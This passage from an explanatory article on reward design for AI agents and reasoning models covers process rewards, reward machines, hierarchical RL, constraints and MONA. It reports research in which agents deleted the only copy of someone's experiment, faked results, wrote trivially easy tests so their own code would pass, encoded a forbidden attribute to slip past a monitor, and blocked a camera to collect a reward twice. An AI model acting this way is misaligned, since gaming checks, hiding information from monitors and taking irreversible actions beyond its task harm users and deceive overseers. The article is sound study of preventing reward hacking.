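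The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its technical report gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. And the model being trained will exploit a learned scorer, while retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but trained the model's reasoning mainly with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. PURE's late collapse supports the third reason, although its results with a few known answers suggest that step scores can still be useful alongside an outcome reward.

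Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can also make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write what scores well instead of what led to its answer.

### Step rewards for long agent tasks

An agent that repairs software or operates a computer may take hundreds of actions, and a single reward at the end gives it little guidance. But judging the actions one by one is harder than judging steps in mathematics. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an agent's action is often not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome.

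Suppose each action earns the change in V(s), the estimated chance of success from state s. Apart from discounting, this is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell's analysis suggests that V is a good choice for speeding up learning, because it is close to the true value of each state. But the bonuses still cancel, as they do with any other potential. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space could ask the user which files to remove, or delete a directory that holds the only copy of somebody's experiment. If both actions raise the chance of success from 10 to 80 per cent, both earn 0.7. If developers reward V itself at every step instead of its change, the bonuses no longer cancel, and the agent can collect more by taking extra steps.

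*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a program instead of a learned scorer to check each step. Every basic operation declares the types of input and output it allows, and the program tests whether the step complies. These checks need no step labels, and there is no learned scorer whose prediction errors an agent could exploit. But they cover only what the declaration specifies, so a database query could pass and still retrieve the wrong customer's records.

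In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 attempts by agents at software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and had annotators mark the first mistake in each. One agent, asked to build a project, deleted the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark counted its attempt as a success. An audit of all the attempts found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. Some agents also faked results instead of computing them.

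Early mistakes tended to lead to more. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of the attempts with a marked first mistake. In 84.1 per cent of failed attempts at software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct.

Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of the attempts to test whether a model could supply step-level feedback. They asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake. The best model for each kind of task found the exact step in 26.8 per cent of failed software attempts and 32.3 per cent of failed computer-use attempts. On the science tasks, which were much shorter, the best result was 63.2 per cent.

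The models' F1 scores for recognising failed attempts were much higher, at up to 69.9 per cent on software and 88.2 per cent on computer use, but these scores are weak evidence that the models could tell good attempts from bad ones. So many of the attempts in the benchmark had failed that a judge that called every attempt a failure would score about 68 and 86 per cent.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to label every step as correct or wrong. Its reward had to guard against a shortcut of its own. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. The average of the two would be 0.5 for a model that calls every step correct and never finds a mistake. For failed attempts, they used the product instead:

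R_c × R_i

Calling every step correct makes R_i zero, and calling every step wrong makes R_c zero, so either shortcut makes their product zero. This product made up 70 per cent of the reward. The other 30 per cent was for correctly judging whether the whole attempt had gone wrong, which gave Scout something to learn from before it could find individual mistakes.

Scout has 4 billion parameters, but it located mistakes better than the large models. When it chose among several finished attempts at each task, the success rate rose as follows:

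| Benchmark | Single attempt (%) | Chosen by Scout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| BixBench | 50.1 | 53.2 |

The largest gain amounts to seven or eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. All three figures measure whether the agent solved the task, so they do not show whether Scout also avoided damaging attempts.

Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier like Scout as a step-by-step reward for training agents, but they have not tried it. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit Scout's errors, as models did with PURE's scorer. The paper also labels a step as an error only if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Deleting somebody else's experiment to free disk space may leave such a path open, so the step could still be labeled correct. To discourage such steps, a designer would have to score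 damage separately, but the two models that audited the attempts disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else they judged.

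## Building the intended structure into the task or the training

An agent can ignore a bonus for the intended steps whenever another route earns more reward. A designer can instead make the steps part of the task, restrict the agent to policies that take them, or change how far into the future training counts rewards.

### Behaviour that an ordinary reward cannot specify

Suppose an agent has to solve a problem and then check the answer, and can use method A or method B at each stage. The designer wants it to use a different method at each stage, but does not mind which method comes first. The reward depends only on the current state and action, as in most reinforcement learning, and the state records only whether the agent is solving or checking.

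Let V(A, B) be the return of an agent that solves with A and checks with B. This is the reward for solving with A plus the discounted reward for checking with B. Both sides of the following equation therefore add up the same four rewards:

V(A, B) + V(B, A) = V(A, A) + V(B, B)

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right. So no reward of this kind can favour exactly the policies the designer wants.

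Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a more abstract version of this example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based only on the current state and action ranks those policies above all the others. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Its state is its position, which does not record how it got there.

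Their paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every experimental setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, but the result shows that impossible cases are not confined to a few contrived examples.

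The designer can avoid the problem by settling on one order. A reward of 1 for solving with A and 1 for checking with B makes that order the best policy, but it also discourages the reverse order, which would have been just as good. A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another, and Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no single reward works in all of several environments, even though each environment has a suitable one.

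### A reward with memory

In the example, the reward fails because the state does not record which method the agent used first. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing memory with a small machine that runs alongside the environment. The machine has a few states of its own. It moves between them when certain events occur, and its current state determines which rewards are available. A machine for "visit A, then B" needs three states:

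| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: A not yet visited | Agent reaches A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: A not yet visited | Anything else, including reaching B | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: A visited | Agent reaches B | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁: A visited | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂: finished | None, because the attempt ends | – | – |

An agent that goes straight to B earns nothing and still has to visit A, whereas a reward for being at B would have given it 1. The agent needs to observe the machine's state as well as its own position, because the best move from a given square depends on whether it has been to A. Combining the two into a single state makes the reward an ordinary one again, so standard algorithms can optimise it.

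For the solving and checking task, the reward machine would record which method the agent used first and reward it for then using the other one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express an either-or preference like this that ordinary rewards cannot, even with a regularisation term added to the objective.

The machine can also speed up learning. An agent that reaches B too early earns nothing, but the training algorithm can compute what the same move would have earned in state u₁ and learn from that as well. By the time the agent first reaches A, it may already have learned how to reach B.

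Reward machines still depend on a function that detects the events. If a machine for the brick-stacking robot moved to its next state whenever the brick's bottom face was 3 cm above the table, flipping the brick would count as a grasp. An event can also occur without serving its purpose. A machine for "open the file, then answer" would give full reward to an agent that opened the file but ignored its contents when answering. And because the machine has a fixed number of states, it could require three checks, but it could not require as many checks as calculations if the number of calculations were unlimited.

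One training method in *Reward Machines* learns a separate option for each move between machine states, while an upper level chooses among the options. This method learns quickly but can produce a worse route. For example, when the task is to bring coffee to an office, the option for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is on the way to the office.

### Hierarchies fixed in advance

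The same short-sightedness can occur when a programmer imposes a hierarchy on the agent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents MAXQ, a method in which the programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies which actions each may use and when it ends. A simulated taxi, for example, has one subtask for getting a passenger and another for delivering them, and both use a navigation subtask that can only move the taxi. The agent learns how to carry out the subtasks but cannot change when they end, so they cannot shrink to single actions as the option-critic's options did.

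MAXQ also divides up the expected return. For a subtask i that calls a lower subtask or action a in state s,

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward while a is running, and C is the expected reward from the end of a until i is complete. Suppose the taxi is one move away from its passenger, every action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. The move contributes −1, the pickup contributes −1, and the remaining eight actions and the delivery together contribute 12, for a total of 10. The reward for driving to a given place does not depend on who is in the taxi, so the agent can learn navigation once and use it for every trip.

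A partial program is ordinary code that imposes structure but leaves some decisions open. In Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, the program makes a taxi choose a passenger, drive to them, pick them up, drive to the destination and drop them off. Training determines which passenger to choose and which way to drive.

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. That measure doesn't count what happens after the subtask ends.

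Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, losing 1 for every move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one:

| Doors allowed | Kind of optimality | Door used | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Recursive | Lower | −3 − 6 = −9 |
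| Both | Hierarchical | Upper | −5 − 2 = −7 |
| Lower only | Hierarchical | Lower | −3 − 6 = −9 |

When both doors are allowed, the recursively optimal robot loses two extra points because the subtask of leaving the room doesn't include the walk that follows. The programmer can correct this by assigning values of −2 and −6 to the doors, but only if those values are known in advance. If the hierarchy allows only the lower door, the robot can't take the best route, and no amount of training will recover the two points. The designer may want this, perhaps because the lower door has a security scanner. A bonus for using the lower door would have to exceed 2 points to have the same effect from this starting point, whereas the restriction works regardless of the difference in return.

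With recursive optimality, the agent can learn a subtask without knowing what it is for, and then reuse it elsewhere. Marthi and colleagues keep much of this advantage while aiming for hierarchical optimality. When one routine calls another, their method passes down the value of each state in which the called routine might end. In their tests, a recursively optimal taxi did slightly worse because it too often took generous passengers to remote areas, where it was badly positioned for its next customer.

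Programmers can also define the subtasks badly. Dietterich describes a version of the maze in which the robot can go back through the doors and the second room's subtask ends when it reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back and forth between the rooms forever.

A fixed hierarchy ensures that each part runs, but not that it contributes anything. ReMA's planner and reasoner took turns in a fixed order, but the reasoner could still return a blank message.

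### Writing a reward for each level

Designers may want to specify both which subtasks an agent chooses and how it carries them out. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, use a language model to turn plain instructions into reward code for both levels. If o⁻ is the previous subtask and o the current one, the two rewards are

upper level: r_H(o⁻, s, o)

lower level: r_L(s, o, a)

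The upper reward can depend on what the agent has just done, which gives it a short memory, and the lower reward can depend on why the agent is taking an action. The method adds these rewards to the existing ones for the whole task and for completing each subtask, so the lower level still has an incentive to carry out the subtasks the upper level assigns, as in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system.

The researchers tested the method, L2HR, in three simulations. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and avoid dangerous areas while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, where the lower level was already fixed, it had to chop vegetables in a given order.

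For comparison, the language model also wrote "flat" rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, from the same instructions. It produced 24 candidates for each method in each simulation. The researchers discarded candidates whose code failed or whose agents did not complete the task. The table gives the percentage of the remaining agents that earned the highest possible score for the task and instructions combined:

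| Simulation | Task reward only | Flat reward | Rewards for both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0 | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| iTHOR | 0 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |

A flat reward cannot express the ordering instructions in Rescue World and iTHOR, because the state does not record the last item delivered. The language model's code often used variables that did not exist. In Kitchen, a flat reward could express the instruction, but only one candidate did so correctly, because the code had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. So part of the advantage comes from making the reward easier to write.

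The percentages leave out the discarded candidates. The 69.2 per cent for Rescue World is 9 of the 13 agents that remained from 24 original candidates. A developer could discard the failures in the same way, because that requires only the task score. But the task score would not identify the 4 of those 13 agents that did not fully follow the instructions.

Thirty people also watched videos from Rescue World or Kitchen and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. Agents trained with rewards for both levels averaged 4.76 for delivering one type at a time and 4.47 for the chopping order, while agents trained with flat rewards averaged 2.42 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding dangerous areas were similar.

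All the tests used simulations with subtasks chosen in advance. Qian and colleagues also did not compare their method with a flat reward that had a memory, such as a reward machine or a state that recorded the last item delivered. Some of the gain in Rescue World and iTHOR may therefore come from memory rather than from the hierarchy.

### Constraints on the steps

Another option is to require a certain amount of the intended behaviour and let the agent maximise the outcome reward within that limit. If c(z) measures the intended behaviour in an attempt with steps z, and d is the required average, the constrained objective is

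maximise E[f(y)] subject to E[c(z)] ≥ d

Training algorithms often handle this with a Lagrangian, which turns the requirement into a term with an adjustable weight λ:

L(π, λ) = E[f(y)] + λ(E[c(z)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower L. λ grows while the agent falls short of the requirement, so the measured behaviour counts for more in L. When the agent exceeds the requirement, λ shrinks, though never below zero.

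In the example with two routes, the intended route succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and the other in 92 per cent. Suppose there is no discounting and a log correctly identifies the route taken. Requiring the intended route in 95 per cent of attempts lowers the expected reward from 0.92 to 0.901. The weight λ should approach 0.02, the difference between the two success rates. A designer using a bonus would have to know that difference to set the bonus high enough. The deliberation cost for ending options had the same problem, since its effect depended on the size of the other rewards. When λ is exactly 0.02, however, the two routes are equally good, so training may swing between them instead of settling on the required mixture.

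The difference between a constraint and a bonus matters more when the measure is faulty. Suppose a designer wants three checks per attempt and counts them in a log. Each check takes time, which lowers the expected outcome reward by 0.01. If each logged check earns a bonus of 0.05, the agent gains a net 0.04 from every extra check, so it keeps adding them until it runs out of steps. If the designer instead requires an average of three, the agent has no reason to do more.

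The three checks may still be worthless. If a trivial check takes less time than a real one and looks the same in the log, the constrained agent will use trivial checks to meet the requirement. The constraint limits how many trivial checks the agent makes. A bonus that stopped after three checks would set the same limit if its weight were high enough.

A constraint can also put more pressure on the agent than a bonus does. Suppose the log misses some genuine checks, so an honest agent never reaches the required average. The weight λ then keeps growing until the agent finds another way to fill the log, or until the outcome reward is too small by comparison to matter much. A small fixed bonus might have left the honest agent's behaviour unchanged.

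Several measures together can specify behaviour that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a set of reward functions can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random). In the solving and checking task, one measure could count how often the agent uses method A and another how often it uses method B, with a minimum of one each. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both requirements. However, the constrained objective above limits averages, so an agent that picks a method at random at each stage also meets them. It uses each method once on average, but half the time it solves and checks with the same one.

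### Training one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers take a different approach with MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduce in *MONA*. They want to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action makes it easier to earn undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA chooses it to maximise only

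rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

In the main coding experiment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but its instructions did not ask it to judge whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed. Small penalties discouraged writing too few tests or very long programs.

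Suppose a model writes tests and then a program to pass them. Thorough tests score 1.0, but the program passes only 60 per cent of them. Easy tests score 0.9, and the program passes them all. Ordinary training adds the test score to the pass rate, so it favours the easy tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.6. MONA trains the first step on the test score alone, so it favours the thorough ones.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash and problems from a cleaned-up version of Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public dataset. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They ran both methods with the same rewards and ten random seeds each. The methods differed only in whether the program's score affected the training of the test-writing step.

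Ordinary training earned a higher total reward than MONA but produced programs that did much worse on high-quality tests not used in training. The ordinarily trained model had learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Models trained with MONA also tried easy tests during training but did not learn to rely on them.

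Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, questions how much of this result is due to MONA. If the scoring model had judged only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have earned the same reward in the first step, and the outcome would have depended on which tests the model tended to write at the start. Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, replied that the scoring model probably gave somewhat higher scores to more complete tests, as a human judge would. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA therefore removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the incentive to write thorough ones probably came from the scoring model.

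MONA also does nothing about reward hacking within a single step. A program can pass even thorough tests by listing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This sometimes happened in the experiment, and the penalty for long programs helped discourage it. Filan also raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer judges an action by imagining what will follow, so an agent can earn approval by making a bad future look good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this incentive remains.

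The overseer also has to base its approval on what it expects to happen, without observing the results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the correct decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the wording by writing more negative summaries for some applicants. MONA prevented this and came close to the best score possible without using nationality.

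The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result of a loan decision by a fixed copy of the model. The model again learned to signal nationality. Like Moonshot's frozen subagents, the copy could not learn to cooperate, but the model writing the summaries could still learn what influenced the copy's decisions.

MONA usually earns less reward than ordinary training because it does not maximise total reward. When total reward accurately measures performance, this means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts did not foresee its value. They advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think it is enough to monitor for reward hacking and correct it.

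A designer can compromise by letting training look a few steps ahead. The researchers tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn the reward twice. Looking further ahead made this cheating more likely. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, they found a distance at which it did the task well without cheating.

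Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined this environment using the original team's published results for a neural-network agent. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Because these figures come from the original result files, they are a check on the published analysis, not an independent replication.

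Heath also ran new experiments in which learned models supplied the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of attempts. The new runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agents mostly failed at the task, so the best one may not have learned enough to cheat.
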